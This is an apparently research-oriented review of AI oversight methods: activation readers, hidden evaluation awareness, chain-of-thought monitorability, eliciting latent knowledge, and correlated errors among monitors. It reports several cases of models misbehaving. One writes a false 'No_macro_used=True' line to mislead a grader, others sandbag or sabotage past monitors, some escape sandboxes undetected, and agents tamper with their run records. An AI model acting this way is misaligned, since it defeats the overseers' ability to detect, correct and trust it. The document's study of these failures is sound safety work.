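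The human figure is an estimate because in many pairs no second researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues took a random score for each proposal from researchers who had not been in the discussion that produced the label, and checked which proposal scored higher. On the 50 pairs where one of these researchers had scored both, agreement was 83%.

The models' results are also imprecise, with a margin of about ten points either way, and almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of guessing. Fable 5 did better, scoring 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answer the same question, models seem to give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

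## Observations of frontier models before and during deployment

Karvonen and colleagues could check a claim about an ordinary model by editing the prompt and running the model again. Developers examining a frontier model before release often have no such test for the questions that matter most, such as whether the model suspected an evaluation or meant to mislead a grader. They also planted nothing in the model, so they don't know the correct answers in advance. How much they can learn from a second reader depends on what else they can check its reports against.

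### Replies in the wrong language

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 examined why early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their NLA to a conversation that had ended in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the idea already appeared in descriptions of tokens before that word, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

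They then counted the languages named in the descriptions of five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The language of the eventual reply was mentioned well before the reply began, while other foreign languages were rarely mentioned. An NLA that just tended to mention foreign languages would not produce this pattern.

The researchers suspected the training data because the idea of a foreign language was so persistent and often appeared before any plausible cue in the prompt. If someone had translated a Russian prompt into English but left the answer in Russian, the model would learn to look for signs that an English-speaking user was "really" Russian. The researchers later found such examples in the training data. Anyone with access to the data can confirm this without trusting the NLA, and retraining without the examples would test whether they caused the behaviour.

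The NLA's contribution is harder to judge. The replies were visibly odd, and an engineer might have suspected badly translated data without it, just as Claude Opus guessed the causes in the NLA case studies that Karvonen and colleagues re-examined.

In another case from the audit, Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, although its written working repeatedly arrived at 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, and they used the NLA to investigate.

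For the sum with the rigged code tool, some NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its own answer instead of the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph supports their account of where the number came from, but it can't confirm their view of the model's intentions.

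### Suspicion of a test that the model does not write down

To measure unverbalised evaluation awareness, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model grader then judged whether each description referred to a test. It counted "This is a safety evaluation context" but not "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code". A transcript counted if any of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. A separate grader looked for suspicions of being tested that Opus 4.6 had put into words.

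They applied both measures to seven evaluations of alignment and nine of capabilities. The NLA measure exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16, and on 7 of those 10 the model's text showed no suspicion. The NLA measure flagged only 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. It was also low for ordinary user traffic and for traffic that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as an attempted jailbreak.

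With 2 flags in 50 transcripts, the true rate for coding work could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation slightly above the 5% threshold is not clearly different from real use. The grader also accepted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a well-known programming benchmark. A model can recognise a benchmark's format without believing that anyone is testing it at that moment.

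In place of a correct answer, the researchers used three manipulations that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test, and checked whether the NLA measure changed accordingly:

1. They compared evaluations with real use. The measure was higher on the evaluations.
2. They steered the model by adding a direction to its activations. The direction came from the difference between a prompt that announces a test and a matching prompt that does not. On all six evaluations, adding it raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure.
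3. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These results held even in transcripts where the model's text showed almost no suspicion, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unverbalised awareness.

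The comparison with real use and the realistic rewrites both change the wording of the prompt, so a reader that only reacts to test-like wording would pass both. The natural baseline would be a language model that judges from the transcript alone whether it looks like a test.

Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so it avoids this problem. But it shows only that the NLA responds to a direction the researchers added, and the model's own suspicions may take another form. In Donnelly and colleagues' model, such a direction could change the signal of suspicion without predicting it.

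The blackmail test was the only evaluation in which more than 5% of transcripts contained an openly stated suspicion, and the NLA measure was lower than the rate of stated suspicion. Sampling partly explains the gap, because the responses run to several thousand tokens and the stated suspicion takes up a small part of them. If it fills 1% of a response, 50 random tokens will miss it about 60% of the time.

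The researchers also checked the NLA's descriptions for tokens right next to the stated suspicion and found no sign of it, so sampling is not the whole explanation. This is one of the few places where they had independent evidence of what the model was considering. The activations at those tokens may not have contained the suspicion, or the NLA may have left it out.

The percentages also depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. Suppose one description in 100 mentions a test, independently of the others. Sampling 10 tokens would then flag about 10% of transcripts, sampling 50 would flag 39%, and sampling 500 would flag 99%. A score of 20% therefore does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions. A developer could use them to check whether a more realistic prompt reduces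 suspicion, but not to certify that a model was unaware of a test.

They considered asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They prefer the NLA because the question might prompt the model to put together clues it had not connected while responding, and because a deceptive model might lie.

### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

During the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the NLA appeared to reveal an intention to deceive. In a training task, the model used a macro despite instructions not to, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. According to the NLA descriptions, the model was thinking about a grader and regarded the line as a way to mislead the grader, though it wrote none of this down.

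A reviewer can discover that the line is false without a second reader, because the macro is in the same script. The descriptions add a motive, which could change how a developer responds, since a careless label calls for a different correction than an attempt to cheat. But nobody can check the motive against the script.

The researchers ran a more controlled test of unspoken reasoning about grading, using the task in which Opus 4.6 has to give an odd number while the system prompt rewards even ones. Without the reward, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. This change in behaviour is evidence, independent of the NLA, that the reward influenced the model and that its text omitted this influence. The result supports the general idea that a model can respond to a grader without saying so, but not the particular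 account of what Mythos Preview intended.

OpenAI tracks a related behaviour that its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls "verbalized metagaming", in which the chain of thought discusses the grading, rewards or monitoring that the model expects. If the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what an evaluation is meant to show, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to stress that these measurements cover only what a model writes. They would not count a case like the false macro line, in which the model wrote no reasoning about a grader.

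### Hard problems solved without written reasoning

How often a developer needs to look beyond the text depends partly on how much a model can do without writing anything. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked this ability in its pre-release tests of frontier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

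凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty.

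Outside researchers obtained a similar but much less certain figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) uses a wider set of tasks to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time without written reasoning. For the earlier GPT-5.5, the figure was 3 minutes. Astra's is hard to determine because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the set contains few tasks long enough to defeat it. The result depends heavily on how the researchers deal with this:

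| Treatment of the 31 short-answer benchmarks | Estimate for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Use them as they are | 2.5 hours |
| Add ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, all scored 0% | 19 minutes |
| Leave out benchmarks on which performance does not vary | 9 minutes |

The researchers settle on 15 to 40 minutes as the most likely range. A score of zero is plausible on tasks that take people days, but the number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary, and using three instead of ten roughly doubles the estimate.

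The raw scores don't depend on that choice. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 39% to 77%. But it solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen number-grid puzzles. So a model that can silently solve a 40-minute mathematics problem may not be able to silently plan 40 minutes' worth of sabotage.

Extra text can also help a model without giving a reader any useful information. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each mathematics problem, Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers had no bearing on the problems, so the gain must come from the additional computation the model performs while processing them, and none of that computation is visible in the transcript.

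The same benchmarks suggest what overseers would lose if models stopped writing down their plans. In one task, Astra monitored another agent for sabotage, with false alarms limited to 1.5%. It caught 54% of sabotage cases when it saw only the agent's actions and 99% when it also saw the chain of thought. GPT-5.5 scored almost the same, 56% and 99%, so a more capable monitor did not make up for the missing text.

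### Control over what the reasoning shows

A model that needs to reason in writing might still leave out the incriminating parts. This seemed fairly unlikely in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) reported that frontier models were poor at following instructions about the content of their reasoning, and treated this as reassuring for safety. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) warns that benchmarks of this ability have limitations, so a low score can create unwarranted confidence.

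By September, OpenAI's assessment had changed. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that the company's internal monitors missed. OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

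The Institute's tests gave similar results. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they have trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers had told the models to leave the content out, so a higher score shows that a model could hide something if it tried. The study has no figures on how often models leave content out unprompted.

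Another Institute experiment tested a monitor that reads only actions. The researchers had models try to break out of a sandbox, a simulated environment that restricts what an agent can reach or do. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate for the newest model tested, which the Institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT, was 32%.

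The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. This was also a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The 45% is still the relevant figure for whether a monitor would notice a model that does try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, so it mostly missed the easier ones.

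Models may also behave differently when they think somebody is watching. In one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them about a monitor. An overseer who relies on written reasoning would then have less to read, even when the task is no easier.

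These findings make some of the favourable results for Astra harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's system flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI counts this as evidence of better alignment and may be right, since other tests also found that Astra respected security restrictions more often. But if the flags depend partly on the chain of thought, a model that writes less that is incriminating will receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would need a measure of misbehaviour that doesn't use the chain of thought.

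There is also evidence that monitoring still works. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and the evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that an agent had successfully altered its reasoning. The known cases can't show how often a model did something similar without writing about it.

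### Training choices that affect the text

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI look for the causes of these trends. They study how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models affect two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains.

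The most important influence on silent reasoning in pretraining is perplexity, which is also what developers most want to improve. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues find that base models with lower perplexity, and so better predictions, go on to reason better without writing their reasoning down. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and model-written training data can increase a model's control over its reasoning.

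They call both measures imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and a model may leave something out without choosing to. Even so, they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the forum user draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and silent reasoning, and calls on every frontier developer to publish its own figures. The correlation doesn't establish that lower perplexity causes silent reasoning, because newer models differ in many other ways. If lower perplexity is the cause, developers can't avoid the problem by giving up some unusual technique, because the purpose of pretraining is to make models better at predicting text.

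Training can also put direct pressure on a model's chain of thought. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) warn that penalising a model for what it writes there can lead it to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour. OpenAI ran a related risk when it accidentally graded models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. After investigating, it concluded that the training was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer finds the evidence fairly persuasive and says it removes about 80% of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

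### Drift away from ordinary English

A model's reasoning may also become hard to follow even if no one penalises it. Davies and Bearman list two forms of this problem. The language of the reasoning can drift, or the reasoning can be compressed into something people can't read. They cite *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* by Schoen and colleagues as evidence that reasoning can become illegible.

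Drift is difficult to measure by counting words. The July 2026 version of the proposal, by Davies and Guest, asked developers to report the proportion of reasoning tokens that belong to human language. A text entirely in English words would score perfectly on this measure even if the model used those words in ways no reader could understand. Davies and Bearman have since replaced the measure with a rubric-based legibility score, much like the one by Emmons and colleagues. Where a language model does the grading, a developer could check its scores by having people read a sample of the reasoning and explain it in their own words.

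Davies and Bearman also audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose. They looked for five things: outside access to the raw reasoning and details of the architecture, the legibility of the reasoning, its faithfulness to the model's actual computation, the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss, and the advantage of monitoring the reasoning over monitoring actions alone. None of the developers reports all five, but at least one has reported each, so publishing this information is feasible. The developers mostly use private tests, however, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements or compare models across companies.

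Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, but its reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Both can be true, because the text may be clear and still contain less of what the model computed. A legibility score would not reveal this difference, so a developer should report legibility separately from how hard the model is to monitor.

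The architecture can matter for the same reason. Journalists have reported that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that lets a model do more reasoning before it has to write anything, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Knowing the design would help outsiders judge whether the model still needs its written reasoning for hard tasks.

Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will deter companies from letting monitorability decline. Astra is a discouraging first test, because OpenAI disclosed the decline and faced considerable criticism but released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman recommend that evaluators with deeper access repeat the audit, either inside the companies or at an independent verification organisation. They could read the raw reasoning and rerun the developers' tests, though they would still have no direct way to find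 out what a model had left out of that reasoning.

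## Arguments about trusting the second reader and the readers after it

When developers can't check a second reader's reports against anything else, they can only trust it because of how they trained and tested it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, described the main difficulty with this in December 2021 and named it eliciting latent knowledge. *ARC's first technical report* identifies the difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

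### A reporter that says what people would believe

In the standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One model, the predictor, receives a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. To predict well, it has to represent what happens in the vault, including things the camera doesn't show. A second model, the reporter, receives the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases where they believe they know the answer.

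Two very different reporters would do well in this training. Developers want the one that *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls "direct translation", which maps the predictor's picture of the world to a human one. The other, a "human simulator", translates only the observations and infers the rest as a person would, so it reports what someone watching the video would believe.

Suppose people label 1,000 videos correctly. Both reporters then answer every question correctly, so no score based on those labels can distinguish them. Now suppose a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. Labelling more videos like this one would penalise the direct translator, because people would label them "still there". Training may also favour the human simulator if imitating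 a person is simpler or faster than translating an unfamiliar representation.

The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* supports using many independent sensors, such as extra cameras, but argues against relying on them. A sophisticated enough system might defeat them all, and it seems dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

Current activation readers have a version of this problem. An activation oracle is trained partly on questions whose answers are plain from the text, so it could learn to give the answers a reader of the text would give. Before its main training, an NLA's describer is trained to imitate guesses that Claude made from the text alone. In the blackmail test, the NLA's description of the scenario as feeling constructed could be a translation of the activation, or it could be what an intelligent reader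 of the same transcript would expect a model to think.

### Proposed solutions and their counterexamples

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would produce a direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and gives a counterexample to each main family of proposals. These counterexamples are conceivable ways for training to go wrong, and no one had observed them in practice.

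Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. This should disfavor a human simulator, which gives the same answer whenever the camera shows the same thing. But a reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among the situations that fit the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without being more accurate. For the same reason, an overseer can't conclude that a reader's descriptions are true just because they change when the activations change.

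The most common proposal was to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI, usually one that must guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. Four years later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used much the same principle in their NLA. The simplest counterexample is a reporter that hides information in its phrasing. To prevent this, entrants suggested removing everything from the answers except their meaning, which is also the idea behind testing an NLA with paraphrases.

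That fix does not rule out the Alignment Research Center's harder counterexample, in which a reporter encodes information in claims that no observation can settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Whether someone has tampered with the camera is also such a claim, so the reporter's answer might be part of the code instead of a true report. In an NLA's description, a sentence about suspecting a test could be used the same way, because nobody can check it against the transcript. The center says this counterexample requires a substantial extra assumption, because efficient codes of this kind may not exist.

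Another family of proposals involves training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. The first predictor is simple enough that direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions, and each later reporter only has to be adapted from the one before it. This could fail when a predictor develops an entirely new way of representing the world, because adding a human simulator for the new part might be simpler than learning to translate it. An overseer who trains a reader on an earlier version of a model runs a similar risk.

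Many entrants suggested that AI assistants could help people label the difficult cases. The center had already allowed for this, because the "human" in its human simulator can be a person with the best AI help available, including AI trained with the help of earlier AI. A related proposal trains the reporter on increasingly careful overseers, H(1) to H(N), in the hope that it will extrapolate to the truth. The reporter may instead learn to imitate a later overseer, H(M), who is more careful than any in the training data but still fallible. Adding readers to the chain therefore makes the imitated overseer harder to fool but doesn't produce a direct translator.

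Training several reporters and keeping those that agree has a similar weakness. It helps only if some of the reporters are direct translators, and human simulators would tend to agree because they all imitate the same people.

The center looks for methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal if it finds a single plausible counterexample. Someone choosing among existing readers can accept a lower standard but needs to know how often each one fails, which the counterexamples don't show. Most of the counterexamples also assume that imitating a person is simpler or faster than direct translation. That may be false for a particular property, especially one that the model represents in a simple form.

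### Evidence that people will act on

Even a reader that solved this problem might not change any decisions. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt imagines a trained reporter that says an action will have terrible consequences and is probably no accident, but people can't see how the action would cause harm, even after someone explains it. Greenblatt expects that the people in charge would not take a costly step such as withdrawing the model, even if the method had very strong theoretical and experimental support. He expects the same for a deception probe that fires at suspicious moments and for deceptive reasoning that researchers have decoded from a model's internals. He thinks the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

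Greenblatt offers no data for this prediction about how people would react. The prediction also isn't evidence either way about whether the reader is right.

One reply is that a reader can lead investigators to facts that anyone can check. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, the NLA's descriptions led researchers to suspect the training data, and the badly translated examples they found there are convincing without the NLA. Greenblatt accepts this use of a reader, for example to help investigators find an input on which the model does something obviously bad. He adds that the investigators must be able to show they didn't search too hard, because enough optimisation might make any model look misaligned. They could do this, for example, by running the same search on a model they have no reason to suspect.

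Another reply is that researchers can validate a reader on planted cases. If a reader has identified the hidden behaviour in 90 of 100 model organisms, a non-specialist can understand that record. People already accept medical tests without understanding their chemistry. But doctors can often confirm a test result later, whereas an overseer may never find out whether a model suspected it was being tested. Greenblatt also already grants that the reader has strong experimental support, so this reply shifts the disagreement to whether the planted cases resemble the real one.

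Some of the uses Greenblatt lists don't require persuading many people. Employees who trust the reader could tighten safeguards around a suspect model, and researchers could use the reader to test ways of removing misalignment. A company could also commit, perhaps by contract, to respond if the reader raises an alarm. Whether anyone would sign such a contract depends on how many of the alarms would be false.

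### What a second check adds

Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts are bad. A reader flags 90% of the bad ones (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the good ones (its specificity). It flags 90 of the 100 bad transcripts and 990 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 90 of its 1,080 flags (8.3%) are correct.

The developer now sends the flagged transcripts to a second, equally accurate reader and acts only on those that both readers flag. If their errors are independent, 180 flags remain, 81 on bad transcripts and 99 on good ones, so 45% are correct. However, the process now misses 19 bad transcripts, up from 10 with the first reader alone. If the two readers make exactly the same errors, the second confirms all 1,080 flags and only adds cost.

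Real readers fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two readers are both wrong about a case:

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the readers' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When both error rates are 10%, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.09ρ. These are the results for the 10,000 transcripts if the same correlation applies to missed cases and false alarms:

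| Correlation of errors | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Bad transcripts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 99 | 45% | 19 |
| 0.25 | 83 | 322 | 21% | 17 |
| 0.39 | 85 | 446 | 16% | 15 |
| 1 | 90 | 990 | 8% | 10 |

A correlation of only 0.25 more than triples the number of false flags. The developer could reduce them by finding a second reader whose errors are more independent or less frequent. Halving the correlation from 0.25 leaves 210 false flags, and halving the second reader's error rate instead leaves 211.

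Requiring a third independent reader of the same quality to agree would raise the share of flags that are real to 88%, but the developer would miss 27 of the 100 bad transcripts. If the developer instead acts whenever either of two independent readers raises a flag, they miss only one bad transcript, but just 5% of the 1,980 flags are real. With a fixed threshold for each reader, neither rule both removes false alarms and catches more bad transcripts, so the developer has to decide which of the two an extra reader is for.

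### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

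A model that judges another's work will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

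Measurements from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models also share some high-confidence errors, though this comes from an exploratory test on only 46 questions.

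Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

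Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and Kohli drew a third of the items from those that divided the annotators most. But the effective number was also about two on a different task, in which judges choose the better of two responses.

Average correlations can also hide the cases that matter most to an overseer, those in which every reader fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that no method of choosing among models' answers can succeed on questions that all of them get wrong. If all the models fail on 5% of questions, accuracy cannot exceed 95%. The share of such questions was close to zero on a multiple-choice science test but clearly above zero when models had to write their own answers to the same questions. Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models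 were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. A report on what a model is hiding is much more like a written answer than a multiple-choice one.

Many developers would choose a second reader from another company to avoid shared errors, but this may help only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested the idea on 15 open models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using linear probes on the models' activations to read whether each model judged a claim to be true. The average correlation between errors was 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was 8.9% across families, compared with 9.8% within a family, and with another type of probe it was slightly higher across families. About half of these shared errors would occur even if the models' errors were independent, so a small drop in correlation has little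 effect.

None of these studies tested monitors on misbehaving agents, and most of the models are at least a year old, so an overseer shouldn't use the measured correlations directly in the table of flags. If one reader sees transcripts and the other sees activations, their errors might also be more independent than those of two readers of the same signal. Gorbett and colleagues' main comparisons don't test this, because they pair answers with answers and probes with probes.

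### Reading the monitor's own activations

An overseer who doubts a monitor can examine it with the methods researchers use on the model it monitors. A monitor may clear a transcript even though its own activations represent the cheating, just as activation oracles have represented a secret word while leaving it out of their answers. The overseer could record the monitor's activations while it reads the transcript, then apply a probe or an NLA to them.

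The overseer has to choose which of the monitor's activations to examine. At an arbitrary token, they may mostly represent the text at that point, such as a file path or an error message. It would make more sense to ask the monitor whether the agent cheated and examine the activation where it answers. Either way, the activations reflect the monitor's understanding of the transcript, not the agent's reasons, so they won't supply evidence of cheating if the transcript contains none. If the monitor writes out its reasoning, the overseer should also check whether reading that text reveals as much with less effort.

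Gorbett and colleagues' experiment shows what this extra level can add on simple true-or-false claims. They compared each model's probability of answering "yes" with a probe on its final-layer activations, adjusting the threshold so that the model and the probe accepted the same number of claims. Pairs of models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time by their answers and 9.1% by the probes. Errors were about equally correlated for the probes (0.28) and the answers (0.25), so the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. Training may explain some of that accuracy, because the researchers fitted the probes to labelled examples but used the models' answers as they were.

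They then added one more level, a detector that read the activations of both models and looked for errors among the claims that both probes accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. A detector that read only one model did equally well, so reading the two together gave no extra evidence of a shared error. A more accurate probe, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, did better than the detector, at 0.90. This suggests that an overseer gains more from improving a reader than from adding another to look for its mistakes.

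Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without labels. They give each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and an overseer can tell this without knowing which claim is true. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The overseer can then prove a shared error rate of at least 6%, while the real rate is 10%.

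A developer could similarly ask a monitor, in separate conversations, whether an agent cheated and whether it did the task honestly, and compare the answers. But this check can't detect consistent errors, so a human simulator that always described the world as people believe it to be would pass every time. Gorbett and colleagues trained their probes on both claims in each pair, which made contradictions less common, and on three of the four datasets the check revealed only 5 to 39% of the probes' shared errors.

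### Readers trained for oversight alone

If accuracy matters this much, developers could train models specifically to be better readers. The research organisation Transluce, which Jacob Steinhardt co-founded, works on this approach. The reasoning is that a model improves at a task when it has many examples and a reliable score, and that oversight can supply both. Overseers would then not have to wait for general-purpose models to become good readers.

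Research on individual neurons offers an early test. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported in 2023 that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations of neurons than people did. A year later, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, trained models for this task:

1. They collected the passages of text on which a neuron was most active.
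2. An explainer model wrote many candidate descriptions of what those passages had in common.
3. A simulator model used each description to predict the neuron's activity on other passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.
4. The best descriptions became training data for a new explainer.

For one neuron, a description that listed word fragments such as "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, while one about technical information scored 0.01.

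The final 8-billion-parameter explainer outperformed GPT-4o-mini, even after GPT-4o-mini had received similar training. This gives some support to the idea that people can train oversight skills separately. But GPT-4o-mini was one of OpenAI's cheaper models, and its size is unpublished, so the result doesn't show that a small specialist can beat a leading general model. The explainer also learned from descriptions written by the trained GPT-4o-mini, so part of its skill came from a general model.

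Choi and colleagues also compared the trained GPT-4o-mini with a human expert on 100 neurons. The model's descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and the expert's scored 0.55. The model had an advantage because the researchers took the best of its 25 attempts, while the expert made about three attempts per neuron.

A common objection to this kind of training is that an explainer may learn to write whatever its scorer rewards. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator could pick up patterns that people can't follow and so reward descriptions that are less useful to a human reader. A defender can reply that the score measures how well a description predicts real activity, not a judge's opinion of it, so a description that merely sounds good will score badly.

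This reply is weaker against a private code, because a code can convey real information to the simulator while meaning nothing to people. Choi and colleagues' best evidence against such a code is that the model still beat the expert, by 0.38 to 0.34, when they replaced the simulator with a model that had no training on such descriptions. The most direct test would be to have people predict a neuron's activity from its description, and Choi and colleagues suggest collecting such predictions to train future simulators.

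Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes a much larger plan, which has no results yet. An assistant would turn a question about a model into a short program that anyone can run. For example, a program that looks for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) would generate 20 tasks of a certain kind and give each to the model with and without the label "[SAFETY EVAL]". Another language model would rate the skill of the replies from 0 to 10, and the program would report sandbagging if the average rating was more than 1.5 points lower with the label. The assistant would have to work out which kinds of task produce that result. It would learn to do this from the recorded outputs of about 100,000 programs, each run on about 10,000 inputs.

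Transluce says that this training data can never be wrong, because each output comes from running the code. Running the code does ensure that the output is correct, but people can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. If the model that rates the replies overlooks a subtle flaw, the gap the program records will be misleading even though the program ran correctly. The program also detects only models that react to an explicit label. A model that recognises tests from other clues might hold back in both conditions, and the program would find no difference.

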